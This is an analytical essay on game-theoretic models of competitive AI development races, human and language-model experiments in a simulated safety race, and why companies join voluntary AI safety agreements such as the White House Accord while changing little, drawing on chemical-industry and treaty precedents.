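A firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain from it only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, competition leaves so little for safety that the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, yet firms still race to achieve it.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which every firm loses 50. Building AGI is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so no firm would do it alone. If three rivals are already racing, a fourth firm that stays out still faces the 20% risk, so its expected payoff is −10. If it joins and has a one-in-four chance of winning, its expected payoff is −8. Joining is the better choice unless the firm's own entry pushes the risk above about 24%. In Dziuda's words, firms in this position "may as well participate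 and hope to be the one that wins". All four would be better off if none of them built AGI.

This is close to Tan's "suicide region". Tan says developers often treat safety testing as an "alignment tax" that uses up computing power and time. In ordinary product development, skipping a test risks the investment and the firm's reputation. Here the test also affects whether the product is a prize or a catastrophe, so the word "tax" understates the value of testing. Tan cites laboratories that shut down their safety teams as evidence that developers are minimising this tax. The closures fit the theory, but the firms may have had other reasons for them.

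Bueno de Mesquita offered the model to explain why AI executives warn about the technology and call for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to cut safety, so a firm can support the rule out of self-interest.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes firms safer when the number of firms is below the critical size, but more dangerous when it is above. This is probably because a firm with few rivals expects to gain from AGI and spends part of any extra resources on protecting that gain. In a crowded race, a firm expects AGI to be a loss on average, and it uses extra resources mainly to avoid losing to a rival. A limit on computing power could therefore raise risk in an industry with two or three developers and lower it in one with ten. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't claim to know the critical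 size for AI, and without it a regulator can't tell which case applies.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

In these models, firms go too fast because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates and because speed improves its odds of winning. Gan (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan's model has three laboratories, and each decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI stronger. Five percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slowing down helps because it gives safety knowledge time to accumulate. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. In the main scenario, the laboratories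 finish in 18 months if they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance drops to 4.1%.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the laboratories' sensitivity to being first so that they would choose that speed. The useful result is how much the contest for the prize and the danger that firms impose on each other each contribute to the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap, but its share depends on the order of removal and averages 65% over both orders. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the danger that firms impose on each other becomes the larger cause. Making each developer pay for all the harm it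 might do would therefore slow the race, but a large part of the incentive to hurry would remain.

Adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same. If every new laboratory brings its own danger, each may slow down somewhat, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The result that more laboratories mean more risk agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and with most of Armstrong's results, although the three models differ in almost every detail. It is the best-supported prediction in this literature, though that support is theoretical.

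The models differ more on how rivals respond when a single firm holds back, and the size of that response matters a great deal to a company considering going first. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down too if a firm credibly commits to caution, and everyone may end up better off. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partway in the main scenario, and that with other prize structures they might not reinforce the restraint at all.

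Gan also considers an industry in which every laboratory publishes its capability research immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research advances all of them. Each therefore bears the full danger it adds, and they all slow to the coordinated pace. This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because the teams in their model know how strong their rivals are but cannot copy them. In practice, however, companies publish late and omit a lot, and Gan notes that published research would also reach foreign competitors.

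In this model, spending more on safety without slowing down does less to reduce the risk. Gan calculates that if every laboratory had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, five times the assumed level, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Gan thinks the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will not slow the race because it requires audits but does not limit speed, though the audits could still make the work safer.

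However, a slower race is not always safer. If the danger came only from having powerful systems in use, and not from the jump to the next system, a slower race could mean more months of exposure. Gan's conclusions depend on assuming that jumps cause half of the danger when the race runs at full speed.

### Firms that copy whoever earns more

In the models above, firms calculate the best reply to their rivals. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, made the weaker assumption that firms tend to imitate competitors who earn more. They used evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies spread through a population over time.

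Pairs of firms from the population race through a number of development steps, *W*. A firm that works safely pays a cost at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe firm pays no such cost and moves at a higher speed *v*, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Each step pays a small benefit, and the first firm to finish gets a large prize *B*. Firms follow one of three strategies:

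- Always safe.
- Always unsafe.
- Conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the other firm's previous move.

The outcome depends on the length of the race. In a short race, the prize outweighs everything earned along the way, and two thresholds for the probability of a setback, *p*, determine the result. Above the first threshold, the firms are better off together if both are safe. Two safe firms share the prize, *B*, after *W* steps, so each earns *B*/(2*W*) per step. Two unsafe firms finish *v* times sooner but keep their earnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns *v*(1 − *p*)*B*/(2*W*) per step on average. Mutual safety is therefore better if *p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

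The second threshold tells us what spreads. Han and colleagues compare how the strategies do on average when half of the opponents are safe and half are unsafe. A safe firm gets half the prize against another safe firm and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe firm gets the whole prize against a safe firm and half against an unsafe one, again *v* times sooner and with probability 1 − *p*. Safety earns more only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe firms are one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

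| Probability of a setback | What spreads | What is better for the firms together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe development | Safe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

Firms face a dilemma only when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development is common, and firms are right to prefer it because the time saved is worth more than the occasional setback. Han and colleagues call this range the innovation zone and warn that safety rules there would make things worse. Above 78%, firms choose safety without any rule.

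Conditionally safe firms don't change these thresholds in a short race. A firm that starts safe against an unsafe rival falls behind on the first step and can't catch up by copying the rival afterwards. With more than two firms, the range above 78% disappears and the dilemma grows, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe firm that wins.

In a long race, the benefits at each step matter more because the prize is so far away. The safe and conditionally safe strategies then spread widely, and the chance of being caught matters more than speed, because a firm that is caught loses its earnings for that step. The dilemma can even reverse, so that firms are more careful than would be best for them. This happens for some combinations of low or moderate risk and detection, and Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking in those cases.

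"Collectively preferred" here refers only to the firms' average earnings. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback hurts the other firms in the race, and the results for the short race stayed the same. Neither version includes customers or bystanders. If an unsafe system can hurt them, safe development becomes preferable at a risk below 33%, and the innovation zone shrinks or vanishes. The result is a good argument against strict rules for products whose failures hurt mainly the company that sells them, but it offers little guidance on a model that could help somebody build a weapon.

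### What people do in the same race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a version of this game with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If the choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share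 of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers kept their small earnings and faced no risk.

A single round is a deadlock, but the accumulated risk changes the game as a whole. A race lasts nine rounds on average, so two players who are always safe can expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect (50 + 9 × 2)(1 − *p*), or 68(1 − *p*), where *p* is the maximum risk. Mutual safety is better once *p* exceeds about 0.13. An always-unsafe player against an always-safe one expects 121.6(1 − *p*), and the safe player gets 5.4. For players who choose one of these two strategies at the start, the maximum risk determines the game:

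| Maximum risk *p* | Unsafe against safe (*T*) | Both safe (*R*) | Both unsafe (*P*) | Safe against unsafe (*S*) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 0.3 (not tested) | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.6 | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

Players can also react to each other, which makes unconditional safety a poor strategy. A player can beat an opponent who is always safe by half a step by choosing Unsafe once, with almost no risk. When Domingos and Han included two copying strategies, one starting safe and the other unsafe, starting unsafe and then copying was the equilibrium at 10% and 60%. Starting safe and then copying was the only equilibrium at 90%. A player who uses this strategy against an unsafe opponent stays half a step behind and avoids the risk the winner takes.

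People responded to risk much less sharply than this. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, which did not support it. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either.

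The 10% group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a modest effect. The comparison is also imperfect, because Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how the first participants behaved, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

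The opponent's last move mattered more. In an analysis that Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80% when the participant had just played safe. In their preregistered model, which accounts for some pairs playing unsafe more often overall, the increase is only about a third and falls just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks. Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma often find similar copying, which makes it more believable here.

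The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, players further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose unsafe again. This may be partly because unsafe moves are what put a player ahead.

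Every participant had exactly one rival. Because the amount of competition never varied, the experiment cannot show that competition lowers safety. It does show that people often take the faster option in a race even when the risk makes it a bad bet. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 7 points each instead of 59, yet participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

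### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared the first five rounds of the same game as played by people and by seven language models, with 60 individual records of play for each model. People made unsafe choices 56% of the time. Among the models, the share ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

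GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%, but it played differently. When Pham and colleagues predicted each player's next move, the opponent's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied more. Their records covered all eleven patterns of play that the researchers identified, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. A simulation that replaced a group of companies with copies of one model would lose most of this variety, including the occasional reckless player on whom the results for larger groups depend.

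Some models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its choices could also depend on labels. Changing the story around the game changed how the model played when the letter P stood for the safe option, but not when Q did. Larger models may well do better, but the researchers did not give them the same test.

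Telling a model to act as a risk-taking executive instead of a cautious one also raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Whoever writes the instructions for such a simulation can therefore decide much of the result. Among people, measured risk tolerance barely correlated with unsafe play. For Claude Opus 5, the game's risk level mattered at least as much as the instructions. Without such instructions, it chose Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk.

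The study also included races with three to five players, but they are a weak test of the prediction that more rivals mean less safety. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs changed along with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time at every group size.

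Firms differ from both kinds of player. A participant risked a couple of pounds and never met the opponent again, while a company has a reputation, lawyers, and a board that can overrule its chief executive. Companies can also talk to each other, and their accidents hurt other people, which could not happen in this game. The human results are most useful as a check on theory. In its standard setting, Domingos and Han's evolutionary model predicts about 98% unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60% and 2% at 90%, but people played unsafely 56% of the time at both levels. The model fits the data only if players copy success weakly and often switch strategy at random. If managers resemble these participants, a regulator who raises the cost of unsafe development past a calculated threshold should not expect the whole industry to switch to safe development at that point.

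## Why would a firm join a safety agreement and change nothing?

Competition explains why a firm would cut its safety work, but not why it would also sign a promise to do more. In the ten-firm example, a member that didn't comply gained goodwill by signing and avoided the cost of the extra safety work. A real firm in that position may also gain a head start on rivals that keep their promises, but it has to hide what it is doing.

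### What a cheating member gains

Suppose membership of an agreement is worth 0.48 to a firm, because customers trust members more and officials consult them. Complying costs 0.20. A member that secretly breaks the rules avoids that cost and gains a further 0.35, but it has to spend 0.10 on concealment. Nobody imposes sanctions. Measured against staying outside, the payoffs are:

| Choice | Calculation | Payoff |
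|---|---|---|
| Stay outside | baseline | 0 |
| Join and comply | 0.48 − 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Join and secretly break the rules | 0.48 + 0.35 − 0.10 | 0.73 |

The numbers are only illustrative. The firm gains the further 0.35 from rivals that slow down because they think it has slowed down too. An outsider doesn't get this gain, because it has made no promise for rivals to rely on.

A member that complies gets *V* − *C*, where *V* is the value of membership and *C* is the cost of complying. A member that cheats gets *V* + *G* − *H*, where *G* is the extra gain from cheating and *H* is the cost of hiding it. Cheating is better than complying if *H* < *G* + *C*, and better than staying outside if *H* < *G* + *V*. When both conditions hold, the firm does best by joining and breaking the rules. In the example, complying is the better choice only if hiding costs more than 0.55.

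As with the goodwill in the ten-firm example, a higher *V* attracts members without making them comply. A lower *V* can be worse. At *V* = 0.10, a complying member gets −0.10 and a cheating one gets 0.35, so honest firms stay out and only cheats join. A cheating member gets 0.45 more than a complying one at any *V*, so complying would be the better choice if only cheats faced an expected penalty above 0.45.

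Some broken promises are easier to hide than others. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but the company can much more easily hide that it gave its safety team too little time with a new model. A firm that follows these incentives will keep the promises that outsiders can check and neglect the rest, so its record on visible promises is a poor guide to whether it keeps the others.

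### Why do outsiders keep rewarding members?

If every member does better by cheating, customers and officials should expect cheating and stop rewarding membership. The value of membership should therefore depend on the share of members that outsiders believe are complying. This example assumes membership is worth 0.80 times that share, so the 0.48 above corresponds to a believed share of 60%. Rivals that expect cheating won't slow down either, so cheating no longer gives a member a head start. A member that cheats then saves 0.20 and pays 0.10 to hide the cheating.

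| Believed share of members complying | Value of membership | Join and comply | Join and don't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The firm does better by not complying in every row. If all firms are like this one and outsiders understand their incentives, outsiders expect no compliance, so membership is worth nothing and nobody joins. Symbolic membership can last only if something prevents this.

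Some members may comply for reasons of their own. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's study of the American chemical industry, gives the example of Du Pont, which was so large that it bore much of the damage from the industry's bad name and had reason to act even if others did not. Suppose three such firms would do the safety work with or without an agreement. Other firms could then join without complying until the agreement had 24 members, of which three, or 12.5%, complied. Beyond that, joining would no longer be worth the effort of hiding noncompliance. This could happen even if outsiders knew that only one member in eight complied, as long as they couldn't tell which ones.

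This arrangement ends if the three genuine firms leave, because the other 21 could then no longer pass for genuine and would leave too. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, calls firms that do the work without joining "loners" and suggests that membership can hurt a good firm's reputation if the other members perform poorly. Fleckinger (2024) similarly finds, in a model of producers that the market judges by their group, that groups tend to unravel unless members compensate each other. In that model, free-riding also leads the more efficient producers to put in more effort, so total quality can end up higher than if the market judged each producer alone.

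Membership can also keep its value because outsiders are slow to learn how members behave. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models people who see each member's record only imperfectly and so judge it partly by the group's past. Members of a group with a good history can stay trusted for some time after they relax their standards, while an honest newcomer to a group with a bad history starts under suspicion.

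When accidents are rare, outsiders take longer to learn whether a member complies. Suppose they start by thinking there is a 60% chance that it does. Suppose also that a complying firm has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year, and a non-complying firm has a 20% chance. After a year without an accident, outsiders should raise their estimate to 64%, even if the firm did nothing and was lucky. One accident should instead cut it from 60% to 27%. A second would take it below 9%, where symbolic membership no longer benefits the firm. On these figures, a non-complying firm goes five years between accidents on average, which is a long time in AI.

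Finally, firms get some of the rewards of signing before anyone can know whether they will comply. On the day of the White House Accord, Trump compared the document to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. By then, the companies already had the political benefit of signing, whatever they did later.

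### A shared reputation and a smoke screen

Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox cite industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole. No company could repair its image alone, so in 1989 the industry's trade association started a joint safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care.

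A shared reputation explains why an industry sets up such a programme, but not why each firm joins, because firms outside it also benefit when the industry's image improves. The motive is strongest for large, well-known companies, which lose the most from a bad image and would be noticed if they stayed out.

Fishermen who want to save a stock have to catch fewer fish. But as King and Lenox point out, a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think, without fixing the underlying problem. AI companies have the same option where the harm would fall mostly on other people.

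Joining can also help a poor performer hide among better firms. Without a common code, firms respond to public pressure in different ways, which helps outsiders tell good firms from bad ones. A common code removes many of these differences and creates what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". The smoke screen works only while outsiders find it hard to measure what each member does.

A poor performer gains when outsiders judge members as a group. Using the earlier figures, suppose outsiders think each of ten members has a 60% chance of complying, and then an accident at one firm lowers their estimate for it to 27%. If they judge that firm alone, the value of its membership falls from 0.48 to 0.22. If they judge all ten by the group's average, the value falls only to about 0.45, but it falls by the same amount for the other nine members.

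Very different companies signed the White House Accord. Basu describes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. He signed the same text as companies that had not supported slowing down. The signatures make these companies look alike, though this doesn't mean that any of them signed in order to hide among the others.

### Insurance, and the two problems it creates

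After an accident, a company can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent, which King and Lenox compare to having insurance. AI companies have reason to want this protection. Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus, Duball reports, and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach.

Membership will protect a company only if judges and the public accept the code as a sensible standard. A written promise can also backfire, because claimants can hold the company to its specific terms. A company that joins for protection should therefore prefer a code definite enough to cite in court but too vague for the company to violate.

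Safety agreements face two problems that have long worried insurers, adverse selection and moral hazard. Suppose an accident costs a firm 5, and membership halves the loss because the firm gets less of the blame. A firm that takes precautions has a 4% chance of an accident, and a firm that doesn't has a 20% chance. Membership then saves the careful firm 0.10 on average and the careless firm 0.50. If joining costs 0.30, only the careless firm joins. This is adverse selection, in which poor performers are more likely to join because they gain most from the protection against blame that better firms provide.

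Moral hazard concerns what a firm does after joining an agreement. Outside the agreement, precautions reduce the firm's expected loss from 1.00 to 0.20, so they are worth taking if they cost 0.60. Inside, each accident costs the firm half as much, so the same precautions save only 0.40 and the firm does better without them. The firm may have intended to keep taking precautions when it joined.

Checks on entry help against adverse selection because they can keep out poor performers, but they do nothing about moral hazard, where a member relaxes after joining. The Frontier Model Forum requires new members to show that their safety reviews can delay a release. To deal with moral hazard, someone would have to keep checking that the reviews can still do so. King and Lenox found signs of opportunism in Responsible Care, which attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters.

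The available evidence on AI companies does not show the same pattern of membership. Wang and colleagues found that companies with high scores on the 2023 White House commitments tended to be early signatories and members of the Forum, which is the opposite of what adverse selection would predict. However, the scores cover only public behaviour after the companies signed, so they can't show which companies were careful beforehand or what members did in private.

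### Heading off regulation

Firms may also join to make a law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this with pollution, as a game in three stages:

1. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for stricter rules. If they do, firms lobby against them.
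3. Firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

Firms can prevent a political fight by cutting pollution just enough that consumers no longer find it worthwhile to campaign for a strict law. As a simplified example for AI safety, suppose a strict law is worth 10 to the public and a successful campaign for it costs 4. If firms voluntarily provide 60% of the law's benefits, a campaign would add only 4 and cost 4, so the public has no reason to start one.

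The cost of campaigning determines what firms do. If it is 10 or more, nobody campaigns and firms don't have to do anything. If it is only 1, firms have to provide 90% of the law's benefits to prevent a campaign, and they may prefer to risk the law being passed. Firms are therefore most likely to act voluntarily when the cost of campaigning is moderate.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on 17 toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time. American releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that releases were lower in states where more people belonged to such groups. They allowed for the possibility that pollution itself leads people to join. Embarrassment is harder to rule out as the cause, because the federal government began requiring companies to disclose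 their releases in 1987. Maxwell and colleagues think the disclosures worked by making regulation more likely, but local criticism could have led companies to cut releases even without the prospect of a law.

Maxwell and colleagues' theory is about firms that actually make voluntary cuts. They assume that firms can't reverse these cuts, for instance because they have built them into their equipment. They find that, under certain conditions, both firms and consumers end up better off than if they had fought over a law, since neither side has to pay for the fight.

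The result changes if the public can see a promise but not the effort behind it. In the simplified example, firms can then promise all the benefits of the law and need only convince people that there is a 60% chance they will deliver. The public expects a benefit of 6, so it doesn't campaign. If the firms deliver nothing, the public gets 0 instead of the 6 it could have had.

Duball describes the White House Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on. A campaign for a federal law would therefore have been expensive, and in the model, companies have to offer little to prevent an expensive campaign. The accord is a single page with no announced enforcement, which fits this explanation but also most of the others.

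Not all signatories presented the accord as a replacement for law. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start. A signature alone doesn't show whether a company signed because it wants stricter rules later or because it is trying to prevent them.

Firms also benefit from preventing a law whether or not they sign. With ten small signatories among a hundred firms, each could leave the work of preventing it to the others. The accord involved six companies, and one company's absence from the White House might have made the whole agreement look weak. Lenox cites a similar result by the economists Segerson and Dawson, in which some firms join even though others free-ride, because membership costs them less than the regulation that would follow if the effort failed.

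### Explanations that need no bad faith

A firm can join, change little, and still honestly report that it complied. The simplest reason is that the promise is vague. Responsible Care's pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

The White House Accord leaves similar room. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies are free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. On signing day, House Speaker Mike Johnson called the accord "a statement of principles" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Two companies could give an outside auditor very different levels of access and both believe they had kept their word. Wang and colleagues recommend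 that future commitments have clear definitions, suit each company's role and be publicly verifiable.

A firm may also promise what it already does. Complying then requires no change and the firm has nothing to hide, so it gets the full payoff of 0.48 from the first example. That is more than the 0.28 it would get from keeping a promise that lowered its payoff by 0.20, and more than the 0.38 it would get from cheating on that promise if rivals do not slow down. A firm that helps write an agreement can therefore benefit by proposing its own current practice.

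The companies helped write the accord. According to Scribner and colleagues, Zuckerberg said that the leaders had drafted a list of principles. Deutscher reported that the companies were already following several of the accord's practices. Such a promise can still make an existing practice harder to drop when money is short, and it may require real changes from a weaker company that signs later.

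Other promises are sincere when firms make them, but keeping them later becomes worse for the firm than breaking them. Suppose breaking its word lowers a firm's payoff by 0.50, because managers dislike doing it and staff may resign. In the first example, cheating is then worth 0.23 and complying 0.28, so the firm complies. If a rival releases a stronger model and the firm loses more from each month of testing, complying may lower its payoff by 0.30 instead of 0.20. Complying is then worth 0.18, less than cheating. Instead of cheating, the firm may publicly rewrite the promise so that it has nothing to hide.

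*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how leading AI laboratories revise their safety commitments unilaterally. When one weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Government can also reduce the outside pressure on companies to keep their promises, as it did in January 2025, when an executive order revoked the previous administration's federal safety requirements. The industry can therefore end up with much weaker commitments even if each company meant what it said at first.

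### When high compliance means an easy promise

A firm complies with a safety agreement if it does what it promised, so it can comply without changing anything. For example, a firm whose safety effort is already at 2 can promise to reach 2 and stay there. A firm that promises to reach 8 and only goes from 2 to 6 has broken its promise, even though it added more safety than the firm that complied.

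*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this argument about treaties. Other scholars had found that states nearly always comply with international agreements even though almost nobody enforces them, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compared them to a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district, despite 75% fewer rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless without noticing that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

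States rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore look at an agreement's "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it requires members to depart from what they would have done without it. Members can gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs stronger enforcement. Members that can't or won't enforce a deep agreement will tend to choose a shallow one and comply with it.

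Several treaties fit this account. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, limited launchers but permitted 50–70% more nuclear weapons, roughly the increase both sides had already planned. Most of the Montreal Protocol's cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified it. Downs and colleagues cite the economists Murdoch and Sandler, who concluded that the protocol formalized reductions polluters were already prepared to make.

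One weakness of the argument is that nobody can observe what members would have done without an agreement. Downs and colleagues estimate this from members' position at signing or from the trend beforehand. They acknowledge some deep arms agreements with little enforcement, including the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe. But they question how deep these were, because the Soviet Union was changing so quickly. They may be right, but the argument is hard to test if exceptions can be reclassified as shallow.

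The effect of signing is even harder to estimate for AI companies. Their safety work grows as their models become more capable, so an increase after signing might have happened anyway. It is also hard to say that a company has changed its priorities if its safety team doubles while its spending on stronger models triples.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

Nearly every explanation can account for a single company that joins and changes nothing. The explanations differ in what they predict about how members behaved before joining and what makes them change course later.

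| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Smoke screen | Members were worse than outsiders before they joined, and they resist company-by-company results |
| Insurance against blame | Firms join when lawsuits become more likely, and they cite membership in their defence |
| Moral hazard | Members' effort falls after joining, compared with similar outsiders |
| Heading off regulation | Effort or promises increase when a law looks likely and weaken when the threat passes |
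| Vague wording | Members openly interpret the same promise differently, and clearer wording changes what they do |
| Promising existing practice | The text matches policies from before the signing, and behaviour continues on its earlier course |
| A promise that became too costly | Members comply at first and stop after costs or competition increase |

Several explanations can be true of the same firm. A company might sign to head off a law, propose vague wording, and later find even those terms too expensive to meet. Comparing members with outsiders also requires measuring both groups the same way, starting before anyone signs. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a difference between the groups comes from which firms joined or from how membership changed them.

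Careful reporting can also make a firm look worse than it is. King and Lenox warn that members of Responsible Care may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. Likewise, an AI company that searches hard for its own failures and publishes them will look worse than one that doesn't search.

Precise promises make it easier to tell deliberate cheating from honest disagreement over vague terms. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s left "naval base" undefined, so states could honestly disagree about what Japan was allowed to build on its Pacific islands. But vagueness can't explain why, according to Downs and colleagues, two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the treaty's limit was 33,000, or why a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. An AI agreement that set a minimum number of days for outside testing would allow the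 same kind of check.

Firms' reactions to the start of serious audits would be especially helpful in showing why they signed and changed nothing. Firms that wanted a smoke screen should oppose the audits or leave the agreement. Those that promised only what they already did should pass without changing anything, and those that misunderstood a vague promise should correct their behaviour once the auditor explains the standard. The White House Accord endorses outside auditors, but an audit can reveal these differences only if the auditor, rather than the company, decides what to examine.

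## Did voluntary programmes in other industries change their members' behaviour?

Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, promised to keep reducing pollution. Researchers have been able to check whether they did, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports since 1987 on the toxic chemicals that factories release. The reports cover companies inside and outside the programme, and they begin two years before the programme started.

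### Dirtier members and no faster progress

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. Each member assessed its own progress once a year. One of the trade association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for ignoring the programme's codes, but it had never done so.

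King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the amounts at which companies must report an accidental spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below the amount they estimated for a plant of its size in that sector and year. A firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size, so a firm didn't get a bad score just for being large or making a dirty product.

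Firms were more likely to be members if they were dirtier than their sector, operated in a dirty sector, were large or had a well-known name. However, King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join after 1990 or that clean firms were leaving, as would be expected if bad members were driving out good ones.

In the main regressions, members improved their scores by 0.045 points a year less than non-members, on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.80. King and Lenox also ran a fixed-effects regression, which removes lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time. In that regression, the gap was not statistically significant. However, the effect of membership could be estimated only from firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, which left little data. Whether members really did worse is therefore uncertain, but King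 and Lenox found no evidence with either method that membership helped.

King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. Members and non-members had been cutting emissions at similar rates before 1990. After that, non-members' yearly cuts grew by about 12 percentage points and members' by only about 1. This difference was significant even with fixed effects. King and Lenox suggest that this may be because the programme drew critics' attention to the firms outside it. Total emissions also depend on output, so members would look worse on this measure if their production was growing faster.

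The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Members could truthfully advertise large reductions, but firms that had made no commitment achieved them too.

### More pollution, fewer accidents

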